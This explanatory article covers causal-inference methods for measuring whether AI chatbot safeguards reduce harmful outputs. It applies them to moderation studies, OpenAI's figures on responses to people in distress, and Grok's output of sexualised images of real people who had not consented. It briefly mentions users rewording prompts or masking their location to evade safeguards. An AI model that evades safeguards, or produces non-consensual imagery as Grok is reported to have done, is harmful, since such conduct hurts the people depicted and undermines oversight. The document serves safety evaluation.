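Sometimes the log contains a variable that lies between cause and outcome and makes the missing comparison unnecessary. Pitts, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery*, where every comparison is missing. Children whose mothers had appendix or gallbladder surgery during pregnancy are more likely to be diagnosed with a behavioural disorder. The cause might be the surgery or the anaesthetic, but in records of about 16.8 million deliveries, no mother had one without the other.

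The researchers treat surgery and anaesthesia as separable components of one exposure. They assume that surgery affects the child only through recorded events $M$, such as infection or premature birth, and that the anaesthetic doesn't affect those events. With $A$ for having both and $C$ for the confounders, the risk under anaesthesia alone is

$$\sum_{m, c} P(Y = 1 \mid M = m, A = 1, C = c)\, P(M = m \mid A = 0, C = c)\, P(C = c).$$

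We take the risk for each pattern of later events among mothers who had both, then average these risks, weighting each by how common its pattern is among mothers who had neither. The result is the risk for mothers who got the anaesthetic but had only the ordinary share of complications.

The assumptions are strong, and Pitts and colleagues don't claim to have fully solved the problem. Surgery might affect the child in ways that aren't in the records. The inflamed appendix, which always accompanies the surgery, might also affect the child. Similarly, if a filter and a model switch always operate together, their effects would be hard to separate with this method. The method would also use the harm rate among answered conversations, which is too low when a filter blocks the riskiest requests.

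Pitts and colleagues also explain how the idea extends to a single empty cell. Suppose teenagers' sensitive conversations carry more risk only because more of them begin in an immediate crisis, and the company labels each first message by whether it shows one. The totals in this table match the invented log, but the split by first message is also invented.

| First message | Unguarded adults | Guarded adults | Guarded teens |
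|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate crisis | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 400 of 4,000 (10%) | 375 of 3,750 (10%) |
| Other sensitive | 120 of 3,000 (4%) | 240 of 12,000 (2%) | 125 of 6,250 (2%) |

Once we adjust for the kind of message, account type no longer matters, so we can use adults without the safeguard in place of the missing group, teenagers without it. Without the safeguard, we would expect 750 harmful conversations among the teenagers' 3,750 that began in crisis and 250 among the rest. That gives a rate of 10% for teenagers without the safeguard, and means the safeguard lowers the overall rate of harmful conversations by 1.44 percentage points.

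This works only if teenagers and adults who send the same kind of first message would run the same risk without the safeguard. Any difference in their intent must therefore show up in the label. The rates for teenagers and adults are equal in the guarded columns, which gives the assumption some support. But the safer model might treat both groups alike while the default model misreads teenage slang, and this can't be checked because the log has no unguarded teenagers.

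The front-door formula uses a variable that carries the safeguard's whole effect. If the safeguard works only by switching models, that variable is the model that wrote the answer. The formula needs some guarded conversations that the default model answered anyway, perhaps because the safer model timed out. Suppose this happened in 200 of the sensitive teen conversations and 20 of them were harmful. The estimate of the missing rate from those conversations alone would be about 10%, with a range of roughly 6% to 15%. This assumes that timeouts are unrelated to risk, but long, complicated messages may both time out more often and lead to more harm.

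### Changing the population or relying on a model

Researchers disagree about which compromise is better. Bonvini and colleagues argue that when some people could never receive one of the options, the average effect for everyone may not be a sensible target. They see a very noisy estimate as an accurate reflection of the uncertainty, and warn that regression can hide the noise by extrapolating, which "merely trades high variance for high bias". Nethery and colleagues reply, in effect, that a regulator has to protect the whole population. The effect for the counties that happen to be comparable may not be the one the regulator needs, so a modest assumption can be justified.

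Susmann and colleagues argue that when an outcome has known limits, analysts don't have to choose between dropping the groups with no comparison and modelling their missing outcomes, because bounds cover the original population without such a model. A harmful-output rate must lie between 0 and 100%, so there is little reason to start with any other method. The company can report a fall of 0.44 to 10.44 points for all 100,000 conversations, alongside the 1.04 points for the 90,000 it can compare. If a fall of 0.44 points is enough to justify keeping the safeguard, that decision doesn't depend on how the other 10,000 conversations are handled.

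For the teenagers themselves, only a further assumption or new data can narrow the range. Using a model is defensible here if the company states the model's assumption next to the result. It could report, for example, that the safeguard prevents 5 points of harm among teenagers if it halves their rate of harm, and 3 points if teenagers without it would fare like adults without it. A reader given only a single figure of 1.44 points for the whole log would not see that about a third of it, 0.5 points, comes from a group never observed without the safeguard.

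## Can thresholds, launch dates or regions supply a comparison?

When a deployment rule violates positivity, an analyst may still be able to compare conversations on either side of a risk-score cut-off, or regions before and after a launch. These designs, which social scientists call quasi-experiments, replace positivity with an assumption about how the harmful-output rate would have changed without the safeguard.

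### Just above and just below a risk score

Take the earlier rule that guards every conversation with a risk score $S$ of at least $c = 0.8$. Scores of 0.799 and 0.801 are hardly different, although the rule guards only the second conversation. A regression discontinuity design estimates the harmful-output rate as the score approaches the cut-off from each side, then takes the difference:

$$\lim_{s \downarrow c} E[Y \mid S = s] - \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[Y \mid S = s].$$

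This equals $E[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid S = c]$, the safeguard's effect at the cut-off, if the average of each potential outcome changes smoothly there. This condition means that the harm rate would not have jumped at 0.8 if the company had guarded every conversation, or if it had guarded none.

If the unguarded rate climbs steadily from 5% at a score of 0.75 to 6% just below 0.8, and the guarded rate climbs steadily from 3% at 0.8 to 3.5% at 0.85, the safeguard lowers the rate by 3 percentage points at the cut-off. Comparing the averages of the two ranges, 5.5% and 3.25%, would give a fall of only 2.25 points, because the guarded conversations are riskier. Analysts therefore usually fit a line on each side and compare the two lines at the cut-off. This method needs a lot of data. Even with 5,000 conversations on each side, the 95% interval would run from about 1.4 to 4.6 points.

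The formula above is for a sharp design, in which every conversation above the cut-off is guarded and none below it is. In a fuzzy design, crossing the cut-off only makes the safeguard more likely, perhaps because some customers have exemptions. The analyst then divides the jump in harm by the jump in the probability of being guarded:

$$\frac{\lim_{s \downarrow c} E[Y \mid S = s] - \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[Y \mid S = s]}{\lim_{s \downarrow c} P(A = 1 \mid S = s) - \lim_{s \uparrow c} P(A = 1 \mid S = s)}.$$

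If the safeguard covers 10% of conversations just below 0.8 and 85% just above, the same rates of 6% and 3% would produce overall rates of 5.7% and 3.45%. Dividing the 2.25-point drop by the 0.75 difference in coverage gives 3 points again. This is the effect for conversations that are guarded or not depending on which side of the cut-off they fall, not for those with exemptions. The method uses the cut-off as an instrument, so crossing it must affect harm only through the safeguard and must never make a conversation less likely to be guarded.

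Nobody can confirm these assumptions from the log, but analysts can look for signs that they fail. One sign is a pile-up of conversations just below the cut-off. If determined users reword their messages until the safeguard stays off, many of their conversations will end up there, and the safeguard will look better than it is. Another sign is a jump at the cut-off in something the safeguard can't have affected, such as the user's rate of harmful outputs in earlier conversations. Analysts should also check whether anything else happens at 0.8, such as staff review, and whether the result changes with the range of scores used.

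Even a convincing result applies only near the cut-off. A company can use it to help decide whether to move the cut-off slightly, but not to estimate the safeguard's effect at a score of 0.98, where the log has no unguarded conversations and the requests may be very different. The company could collect better evidence by randomising whether the safeguard applies to conversations near the cut-off.

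### Deleted comments on Facebook

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2023) applied a fuzzy design to 412 million English-language Facebook comments that American adults posted between June and August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one cut-off unless readers chose to view all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a higher cut-off and warned the users who had posted them. The design was fuzzy because users could report comments below the cut-offs, and other systems could exempt comments above them.

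For each thread, and separately for each user, the researchers took the first comment that scored within 5 percentage points of a cut-off and tracked what happened afterwards. They measured rule-breaking by counting the later comments that Facebook hid or deleted.

| Outcome after a deletion | Average just below the cut-off | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later comments hidden or deleted, short threads | 1.5 | −0.95 | −1.59 to −0.30 |
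| All later comments, short threads | 27.7 | −13.2 | −21.2 to −5.1 |
| User's comments hidden or deleted within 7 days | 0.23 | −0.12 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| User's comments and posts within 7 days | 13 | −4.6 | −6.0 to −3.1 |

The user figures are for people with no recent violations. In short threads, which had at most 20 comments before the deletion, rule-breaking also fell among people other than the one whose comment Facebook had deleted. In longer threads the researchers found no significant effect, though the intervals were wide. Hiding comments had no significant effect on anything they measured.

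Part of the drop in rule-breaking came from people commenting less. Going by the table, the share of later comments that Facebook hid or deleted in short threads fell from about 5.4% to 3.8%, a reduction of roughly 30%. Their number fell by about 63%. The effect on users' rule-breaking lasted longer than the effect on how much they posted. Over 28 days, deletion reduced hidden or deleted comments per user by 0.19, while the change in total posting was no longer significant. Most of that 0.19 may come from the first week, when the reduction was already 0.12, although the two figures come from different samples.

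The checks supported the design, since scores did not pile up at either cut-off and repeating the analysis on the period before each comment showed no significant jumps. The study still has important limits. At the deletion cut-off, it compares deletion with hiding, because Facebook was already hiding comments just below that score. It measures effects only at the two cut-offs, and hiding might work better at a higher score. Because the outcome depends on Facebook's own enforcement, a user who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have improved.

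### Flagged edits on Wikipedia

Studies of Wikipedia's edit filter show how much such results can depend on the details of an analysis. A model scores each edit for the likelihood that it is damaging, and a tool called RCFilters flags edits above several cut-offs for volunteers to review, but does not block them. Two teams used edits scoring within 0.03 of a cut-off to estimate how much a flag increases the chance that someone reverts (undoes) the edit.

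*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studied 23 language editions and found large jumps in the chance of a revert. It rose from about 5.6% to 17% at the lowest cut-off, from about 25% to 47% at the middle one, and from about 73% to 80% at the highest. *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used?* (Wang and Zhu, 2022) analysed 4 million edits from 17 editions over an overlapping period and found much smaller effects.

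| Flag | Odds of a revert multiplied by (TeBlunthuis and colleagues) | Odds of a revert multiplied by (Wang and Zhu) |
|---|---|---|
| May be damaging | 3.4 | 1.02 |
| Likely damaging | 2.7 | 1.03 |
| Very likely damaging | 1.5 | 1.20 |

The reason for the disagreement is unclear, but changes to the cut-offs over time may explain it. TeBlunthuis and colleagues worked out which cut-offs were in force when each edit was made, while the formula in Wang and Zhu gives each edition a single cut-off per flag. If using a single cut-off put some edits on the wrong side of it, the estimated jump would have shrunk. An AI company that changes its cut-offs should therefore store the cut-off in force with every conversation.

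The effect also varied between communities. Wang and Zhu found that the lowest flag raised the chance of a revert by about 2.4 percentage points in small editions but had almost no effect in medium and large ones. The highest flag had its largest effect in large editions. They checked that features such as an edit's length did not jump at the cut-offs. But such checks can't detect a second intervention at the same cut-off. TeBlunthuis and colleagues knew of bots on some editions that automatically reverted edits above the highest cut-off, so the bots may have caused some of the jump in reverts there.

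The Facebook study measures how people post after a deletion, and the Wikipedia study measures how volunteers respond to a flag. Both show that researchers can study a classifier's cut-offs this way on a live platform. But neither measures an AI model's outputs, so they provide no evidence that a chatbot safeguard reduces harmful outputs.

### Rules with several inputs

A company's rule may combine many inputs instead of using a single score. *Algorithm as Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) develops the idea for such rules when there are two options, and *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) extends it to any number of options.

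The method replaces the propensity score, which is 0 or 1 under a deterministic rule, with an average over nearby cases. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that the rule guards a conversation with features $x$, and let $B(x, \delta)$ be the set of points within a distance $\delta$ of $x$. The approximate propensity score is

$$\lim_{\delta \to 0} \frac{\int_{B(x,\delta)} \pi(x^*)\, dx^*}{\int_{B(x,\delta)} dx^*}.$$

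This is 1 for a conversation well inside the guarded region and one half for a conversation on a smooth boundary between guarded and unguarded regions. In practice, the analyst uses a small positive $\delta$. With a cut-off of 0.8 and a $\delta$ of 0.05, a conversation that scores 0.79 has neighbours from 0.74 to 0.84. Two-fifths of that range is guarded, so the conversation's approximate score is 0.4. A conversation at 0.83 has an approximate score of 0.8.

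The analyst keeps the conversations with scores strictly between 0 and 1, then regresses harm on guarded status and the approximate score. When the rule is too complicated to integrate, the analyst can estimate each score by running the rule on random points near the conversation and calculating the share it would guard. This requires a working copy of the rule, which an AI company should have. It also requires inputs that vary continuously, so it can't fill a gap between two categories such as "everyday" and "sensitive".

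To evaluate policies that differ greatly from the current one, Narita and colleagues assume that the difference in effect between any two options is the same for everyone. They used the method on data from Mercari, an online marketplace with a deterministic rule for offering coupons, and predicted that offering more coupons would bring in more revenue than it cost. The assumption of a constant difference is hard to defend for a safeguard whose effect varies by topic, as it does in the invented log. Without it, the method estimates the effect only for conversations on the boundary, which is still useful for evaluating a small change to the rule.

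Age could in principle supply a comparison for the sensitive teen conversations. Suppose the log recorded exact ages, and that around the 18th birthday harm rates were 4% with the safeguard and 8% without it. The share of sensitive conversations that are guarded drops from 100% to 80% at 18, so the overall harm rate would rise from 4% to 4.8%. Dividing this 0.8-point rise by the 0.2 drop in coverage gives the safeguard's true effect, a 4-point reduction. But dividing by 0.2 multiplies any error by five. If other teen account rules ending at 18 also raised harm by 0.4 points, the estimated reduction would be 6 points instead of 4. And even a perfect estimate for 17-year-olds might not hold for 13-year-olds.

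### Regions before and after a launch

Suppose a company launches a safeguard in one region and not in another. Here are invented harmful-output rates for the two regions.

| Region | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the safeguard | 4.0% | 2.5% | −1.5 points |
| Without it | 3.0% | 2.4% | −0.6 points |

Comparing the regions after the launch would suggest that the safeguard does nothing, since the first region still has slightly more harm. Comparing the first region with its own past would credit the safeguard with the whole 1.5 points, although harm also fell where there was no safeguard. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other. Let $D = 1$ for the region that gets the safeguard, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be the outcomes before and after the launch. The estimate is

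$$E[Y_2 - Y_1 \mid D = 1] - E[Y_2 - Y_1 \mid D = 0] = -1.5 - (-0.6) = -0.9 \text{ points}.$$

Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, set out the conditions under which this is the safeguard's effect in the region that got it. The main one is parallel trends, which means that the average outcome in both regions would have changed by the same amount without the safeguard:

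$$E[Y_2^0 - Y_1^0 \mid D = 1] = E[Y_2^0 - Y_1^0 \mid D = 0].$$

This implies that without the safeguard, the first region's rate would have fallen by 0.6 points to 3.4%. The actual rate was 2.5%. The regions can have different rates of harm, but the comparison assumes that only the safeguard changes the difference between them. If the company chose the first region because of a temporary spike in harm, the rate would have fallen there anyway, and the safeguard's estimated effect would include that fall.

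The safeguard must also have no effect before it starts. If the company announces the launch and users rush to make harmful requests first, the pre-launch rate of 4.0% will be too high. If the rate would have been 3.7% without the announcement, the true effect is 0.6 points instead of 0.9. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) provides a way to examine this problem together with violations of parallel trends. Finally, the safeguard must not affect the comparison region, so users who mask their location to avoid it are a problem here too, which matters for regional restrictions like those on the chatbot Grok.

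### Percentage points or ratios?

The same four rates give a different answer on a ratio scale. Harm fell to 62.5% of its earlier level in the region with the safeguard and to 80% in the other. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.78, a reduction of 22%.

Subtraction and division give different estimates because they rely on different assumptions. If we subtract, we assume that without the safeguard harm would have fallen by 0.6 points in both regions, leaving the first at 3.4%. If we divide, we assume that it would have fallen by a fifth in both, leaving the first at 3.2%. The safeguard's estimated effect is therefore 0.9 points (26%) under the first assumption and 0.7 points (22%) under the second, and at most one of these assumptions can be exactly right.

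Whether we subtract or divide the rates can determine whether a useless safeguard appears to work. Suppose the safeguard does nothing, but a model update halves harm everywhere. The rate falls from 4% to 2% in the region with the safeguard and from 3% to 1.5% in the region without it. Subtracting one fall from the other wrongly attributes a reduction of 0.5 percentage points to the safeguard, while comparing the ratios correctly shows no effect.

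Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, work out when parallel trends holds regardless of the scale used to measure the outcome. In essence, the population must consist of a part where treatment is as good as random and a part where untreated outcomes have the same distribution in both periods. Either part can be the whole population. The choice of scale is a problem when the analyst compares the rates of whole regions or customers, but not when the outcome is a yes or no for each conversation, because recoding those two values doesn't change whether the trends are parallel.

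Earlier data can help the company choose a scale. Suppose the two regions had rates of 4.8% and 3.6% a few months earlier. The gap then shrank from 1.2 points to 1.0 before the launch, but the first rate was a third higher than the second both times, which would favour the ratio scale. If earlier data fit both scales about equally well, the company should report both results.

### One region with the safeguard and one without

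With a million conversations per region in each period, the usual formula would give a 95% interval of about 0.83 to 0.97 points around the estimate of 0.9. This interval is too narrow because it leaves out events that can affect a whole region at once, such as a school holiday or a popular new trick for getting around the model's rules. Logging more conversations doesn't average such events out, and with only one region in each group, we can't separate their effects from the safeguard's.

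Roth and colleagues recommend calculating uncertainty at the level at which treatment was independently assigned. Here that level is the region, so the company has two observations rather than 4 million. Standard methods need many regions with the safeguard and many without it. Other methods can handle a small number of treated regions, but they rely on further assumptions. One is a permutation test, in which the analyst pretends that each region in turn got the safeguard and repeats the calculation. If every region was equally likely to get the safeguard, the region that actually got it would show the largest fall by chance 5% of the time with 20 regions and 50% of the time with two.

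Analysts also check whether the regions moved in parallel before the launch. The check is worth doing, but Roth and colleagues warn that such tests often miss real differences in trends, and that reporting only results that pass can add bias. They describe a better way to use the earlier data, which assumes that the trends diverge no more after the launch than before. If the gap between the regions had earlier changed by up to 0.4 points from one period to the next, the safeguard's effect would be a fall of between 0.5 and 1.3 points, before allowing for chance.

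When no single region is a good match for the guarded region, the analyst can build a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of unguarded regions, with weights chosen to reproduce the guarded region's history before the launch. Suppose that for two years before the launch, the guarded region's rate closely followed the average of two other regions. Those two regions now have rates of 2.4% and 4.2%, so the synthetic rate is 3.3%. If the guarded region's rate is now 2.5%, the safeguard's estimated effect is a fall of 0.8 points. This assumes that, without the safeguard, the same weights would have kept matching the guarded region's rate after the launch.

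A synthetic control is more believable with a long history of data before launch, but companies often change their models and rarely have two stable years. The method also works poorly if the company launches first where harm is highest, because no average of regions with less harm can reach that level. *Difference-in-Differences Meets Synthetic Control* (2025) combines the two methods so that the estimate is valid if either method's assumptions hold.

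### Launching in stages, or everywhere at once

Launching in one region after another gives the company several comparisons, and a single local event is less likely to explain all of them. A staggered launch also makes the parallel-trends assumption partly testable, as *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes. However, the regression that analysts traditionally use can badly misestimate the effect if it changes over time.

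Suppose two regions would both have a steady harm rate of 4% without the safeguard. The safeguard cuts this by 1 percentage point in its first month and by 3 in its second, perhaps because the company fixes early faults.

| Region | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in month 2 | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| Launch in month 3 | 4% | 4% | 3% |

From month 1 to month 2, harm falls by 1 point in the first region and doesn't change in the second, so comparing them correctly shows that the safeguard lowers harm by 1 point. But from month 2 to month 3, harm falls by 1 point in the second region and by 2 in the first. Using the first region as the comparison makes the safeguard appear to raise harm by 1 point. Roth and colleagues call this a "forbidden" comparison because both regions already have the safeguard. The standard regression, which adjusts for region and month, averages the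 two results and finds no effect.

Newer methods compare regions only with those that don't have the safeguard yet. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) uses one of these methods to study software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor at different times. It uses data on projects that weren't using Cursor at the time to predict what would have happened without it, then subtracts the prediction from the actual outcome. In the example above, such a method could estimate the effect in month 2 but not in month 3, when every region has the safeguard. A company that wants to measure long-term effects therefore needs to introduce the safeguard much later in some regions.

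If the company launches everywhere on the same day, the only comparison is with the past. An interrupted time series extends the earlier trend beyond the launch date and treats any departure from it as the safeguard's effect. This works only if nothing else that affects harm changes around that date, which is unlikely when a product's models, filters and users change constantly. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare Wikipedia before and after its scoring system launched, but reverts varied so much over time that they couldn't measure the change.

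If the company updates the model at the same time as it introduces the safeguard, and only in the region with the safeguard, no method can separate the two effects using these data. An update in both regions cancels out only if it has the same effect in both, on the scale the analyst uses. The company should keep the model fixed in both regions during the comparison, or at least log every version change so that the analyst can drop the affected weeks.

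### Using the delay before moderators act

Another problem with comparing a user's behaviour before and after an intervention is that people may calm down on their own. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) examined whether comment removal itself made users behave better on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Moderators there had removed 22,788 comments for breaking the rules.

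The first analysis was an interrupted time series of 2,752 removals, which compared each commenter's ten comments before and after the removal. Afterwards, commenters broke fewer rules, swore less and won more arguments. But their rule-breaking had been rising until the removal, so they may have written the offending comment when they were angriest, and might have improved even if it had stayed up.

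To separate the two explanations, the researchers used delays in moderation. Moderators took more than two hours to act in about 40% of cases, and some authors posted again before moderators removed their offending comment. The researchers compared each author's last comment before the removal with the first one after it. They then matched the author with someone whose offending comment stayed up slightly longer, and measured that person's change at the same point in time. Subtracting the second change from the first removes the effect of time passing.

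This left 775 matched pairs for comments in other discussions and 1,139 for comments in the same one. In both sets, authors were less likely to break a rule in their next comment after a removal, and the difference from the matched authors was statistically significant. The researchers found no convincing evidence that removal caused any of the other improvements. For example, authors wrote longer comments in the same discussion after a removal, but so did the matched authors, whose removals came later.

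The result covers only the next comment from people who kept posting. Commenters left the forum more often after a removal, and those active enough to comment during the wait broke more rules than the others. The researchers call their work exploratory because they revised their hypotheses during the study.

Most chatbot safeguards act immediately, so there is no delay to use for a comparison. For this reason, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose cut-offs over delays when studying Facebook's automated system. Delays are more useful for studying account restrictions that follow a human review. A company could compare users whose restriction has just started with similar users still waiting for theirs, as long as the wait isn't related to how they would behave. That condition fails if reviewers deal with the most dangerous accounts first, because the restricted accounts would then be more dangerous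 than those still waiting.

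## What do published figures for deployed chatbots show?

The designs in the previous section all need some conversations that went without the safeguard or got it later. Published figures for chatbots in real use rarely include such conversations. Most compare a product with its past, and some give a single rate with no comparison. Such figures can show that a problem exists and roughly how common it is, but they seldom identify what a safeguard changed.

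### OpenAI's update for people in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims that responses falling short of the company's guidelines were 65% to 80% less common after the October 3 update to ChatGPT's default model than with the August 15 version. The post also gives clinicians' ratings of answers and results from offline tests, in which an automated grader scores each model on a fixed set of difficult conversations.

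| Topic | Fall in undesired responses in real use | Test answers that met the guidelines, August and October | Fall in undesired responses, clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

The clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, an older model, so their column has a different baseline from the other two. The offline tests compare the August and October models on the same conversations, so a change in users can't explain the difference. But OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates are not representative of average traffic.

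A test made up only of the older model's failures favours the newer model. Suppose two models each fail in 10% of conversations, and one model's failures are unrelated to the other's. The older model would score 0% on this test and the newer one 90%, although neither is better.

The figures from real use avoid this problem, but they imply a comparison between two periods. The post describes no group of users who kept the August model after October 3, so we don't know how it would have handled October's conversations. Around the same time, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, added reminders to take breaks, and rerouted sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. For self-harm, the company credits the 65% to "additional safeguards and the improved model" together.

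Rerouting can also lower a model's failure rate simply by sending its hardest conversations to other models, so an analyst would have to count failures across all the models.

Sensitive conversations are also rare, so a small change in how they are detected can have a large effect on a before-and-after comparison. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that found 90 of those 100 and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other messages would produce about 1,000 false alarms. If 20 of 200 flagged conversations contain an undesired response, the rate is 10%. If a revised detector flags another 200 harmless conversations, the rate drops to 5% even though the model hasn't changed. OpenAI cautions that small differences in measurement can matter a lot, and that its future figures may not be comparable with past ones.

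Two clinicians rating the same response agreed on whether it was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and equally common for good and bad responses, each clinician is wrong about 13% to 18% of the time. At a 15% error rate, a true fall in undesired responses from 40% to 10% would look like a fall from 43% to 22%. The measured reduction would be about half instead of three-quarters, so the reductions based on clinicians' ratings may well be too low.

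All three kinds of evidence favour the October model, and it probably handles difficult conversations better, but the size of its effect in real use is much less certain. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. To identify the model's effect, the company could have kept a small random share of users on the August model, with the other safeguards the same for everyone. It could also have launched the October model region by region, which would have allowed a difference-in-differences estimate.

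### OpenAI's later reports

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1, published in November 2025, reports early measurements from real use alongside offline tests. It explains that the offline conversations are close to a worst case, and that many are long and begin with bad answers from earlier models. Measurements from real use show how common a problem is and reflect changes in how people use the product. This makes them useful for monitoring, but those changes make it harder to estimate a model's effect because they can look like changes in the model.

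Offline and online measurements can disagree. OpenAI found that GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, did worse than its predecessor on offline self-harm tests, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable self-harm responses during "online experimentation". It planned to investigate the disparity. OpenAI later reported offline scores of 93.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant and 88.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant.

One possible explanation is that the scores describe different systems. OpenAI has said it runs these tests on the base model without system-level safeguards, which may catch some of the model's mistakes in the product. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a change.

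Online experimentation usually means giving different users different versions at the same time, which would supply the concurrent group that the October 2025 figures lack. But we would need to know how many self-harm conversations each group contained. The offline failure rate rose from 6.4% to 11.6%, a factor of about 1.8. If the rate in real use had risen from 1% to 1.8%, an 80% chance of detecting the increase would require about 3,400 self-harm conversations per group. OpenAI earlier estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so finding that many would mean screening nearly 7 million messages per group, which ChatGPT has enough users to supply but most chatbots don't.

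OpenAI's more recent *safety summaries* are short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the summaries improved safe responses with GPT-5.5 Instant by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. In long single conversations, broader updates improved safe responses by 50% and 16%, respectively. These results come from internal tests, and the post gives no figure for real use. It also doesn't specify whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 40% to 90%.

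A deployment log would not easily fill this gap, because the company writes summaries only for users who meet its risk criteria, and may well write one for all of them. The company could identify the effect by writing a summary for everyone who meets the criteria, but giving the model the summaries for only a randomly chosen subset of these users. That would withhold a possible protection from people at high risk, so testing stored conversations with and without the summary may be more acceptable.

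### Restrictions on Grok's images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X that posts images at users' request. In late December 2025 it began producing large numbers of sexualised images, many of real people who had not consented. X responded with three kinds of restriction. On January 9, 2026, it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers (Bloomberg Law, *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content*, 2026). On January 14, it announced a restriction on editing images of real people that also applied to subscribers. It also blocked some images of real people in places where such images are illegal (Kapoor, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, 2026).

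Four groups measured the problem. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) used a random sample of images from before the restrictions. Conger, Freedman and Thompson made a separate estimate for the New York Times in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026). AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) has figures from before and after the first restriction. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou studied conversations from several weeks after all three in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026).

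| Source | Period | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Dec 29 – Jan 8 | 20,000 images | Photorealistic sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | Jan 1 – 7 | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | Dec 25 – Jan 1 | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
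| AI Forensics | Jan 13 – 14 | Images from Grok's account | People in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | Feb 19 – Mar 27 | 50,041 conversations with a Grok image | Grok fulfilled an explicit request for an intimate image of a real person | 2.94% to 3.05% |

The 65% and 3% figures measure different things, so comparing them does not show that the restrictions prevented 95% of the harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted any sexualised, photorealistic image of a person, without looking at the prompts or at whether anyone had consented. Fontana and colleagues counted conversations that contained both an explicit request and an image that fulfilled it. Their lower figure leaves out 57 conversations in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture.

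The figures depend heavily on the definition used. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and the New York Times studied overlapping days, before any restriction, and reported 65% and 41% respectively. An analyst who used the first figure for "before" and the second for "after" would report a fall of more than a third, although no safeguard had changed.

Human checking also lowered the later figure. A language model flagged 2,643 of the 50,041 conversations, or 5.3%, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of the total. The 65% comes from an AI classifier that the Center for Countering Digital Hate rates at 95% on a combined measure of precision and recall. Fontana and colleagues also left out 1,436 conversations because the images were no longer available, perhaps because users or moderators had removed them. Including these conversations would make the rate 2.96% if none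 of them counted and 5.75% if all of them did.

The sampling also differed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew images at random from the 4.6 million that Grok had posted. Fontana and colleagues visited Grok's page at random times and collected about twenty recent conversations on each visit. A busy hour therefore contributed no more than a quiet one, which would make sudden bursts of abuse look smaller. Nine users also had a large influence on the result, accounting for a fifth of the confirmed cases.

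Fontana and colleagues describe their figure as a rate after the restrictions. They say that without a comparable earlier period, they can't tell whether the problem grew, shrank or stayed the same.

The figures from AI Forensics are a better basis for comparison because the same organisation measured the same kind of image twice. But the users had changed between the measurements. Verified users made 22% of the images before the subscription limit and virtually all of them afterwards. Suppose that 10% of verified users' images had always shown people in minimal attire, compared with 61% of other users' images. Removing the other users would then have cut the overall share from about 50% to 10%, even if Grok treated every request exactly as before.

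Those two rates are invented, and the real gap between the groups may have been much smaller. AI Forensics could check this by calculating the earlier rate for verified users alone. The share had also already fallen below 10% around the time X announced its content restriction, so the subscription limit or earlier, unannounced changes may have caused much of the fall.

Public attention was also changing quickly. Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk drew attention to the feature, and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. After a fourteenfold increase, the number of images would probably have fallen somewhat even without any restriction.

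For the subscription limit, a better estimand than the share of images that are harmful would be the number of harmful images made by everyone who had access before the limit, including those who lost it. If the limit had removed 90% of all images, harmful and harmless alike, the number of harmful images would have fallen by 90% but the share would have stayed the same. The estimand should also cover Grok's app and website, because figures for public posts on X can't show whether use moved there.

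The content restriction applied to all users on X, so X has no unrestricted users to compare them with over the same weeks. The subscription limit did not affect access for people who had subscribed before January. Comparing their images before and after the content restriction, using the same definition and human checks, would therefore remove the change in user mix but not the change in public attention. The block by jurisdiction might allow a difference-in-differences estimate if X disclosed where and when it applied.

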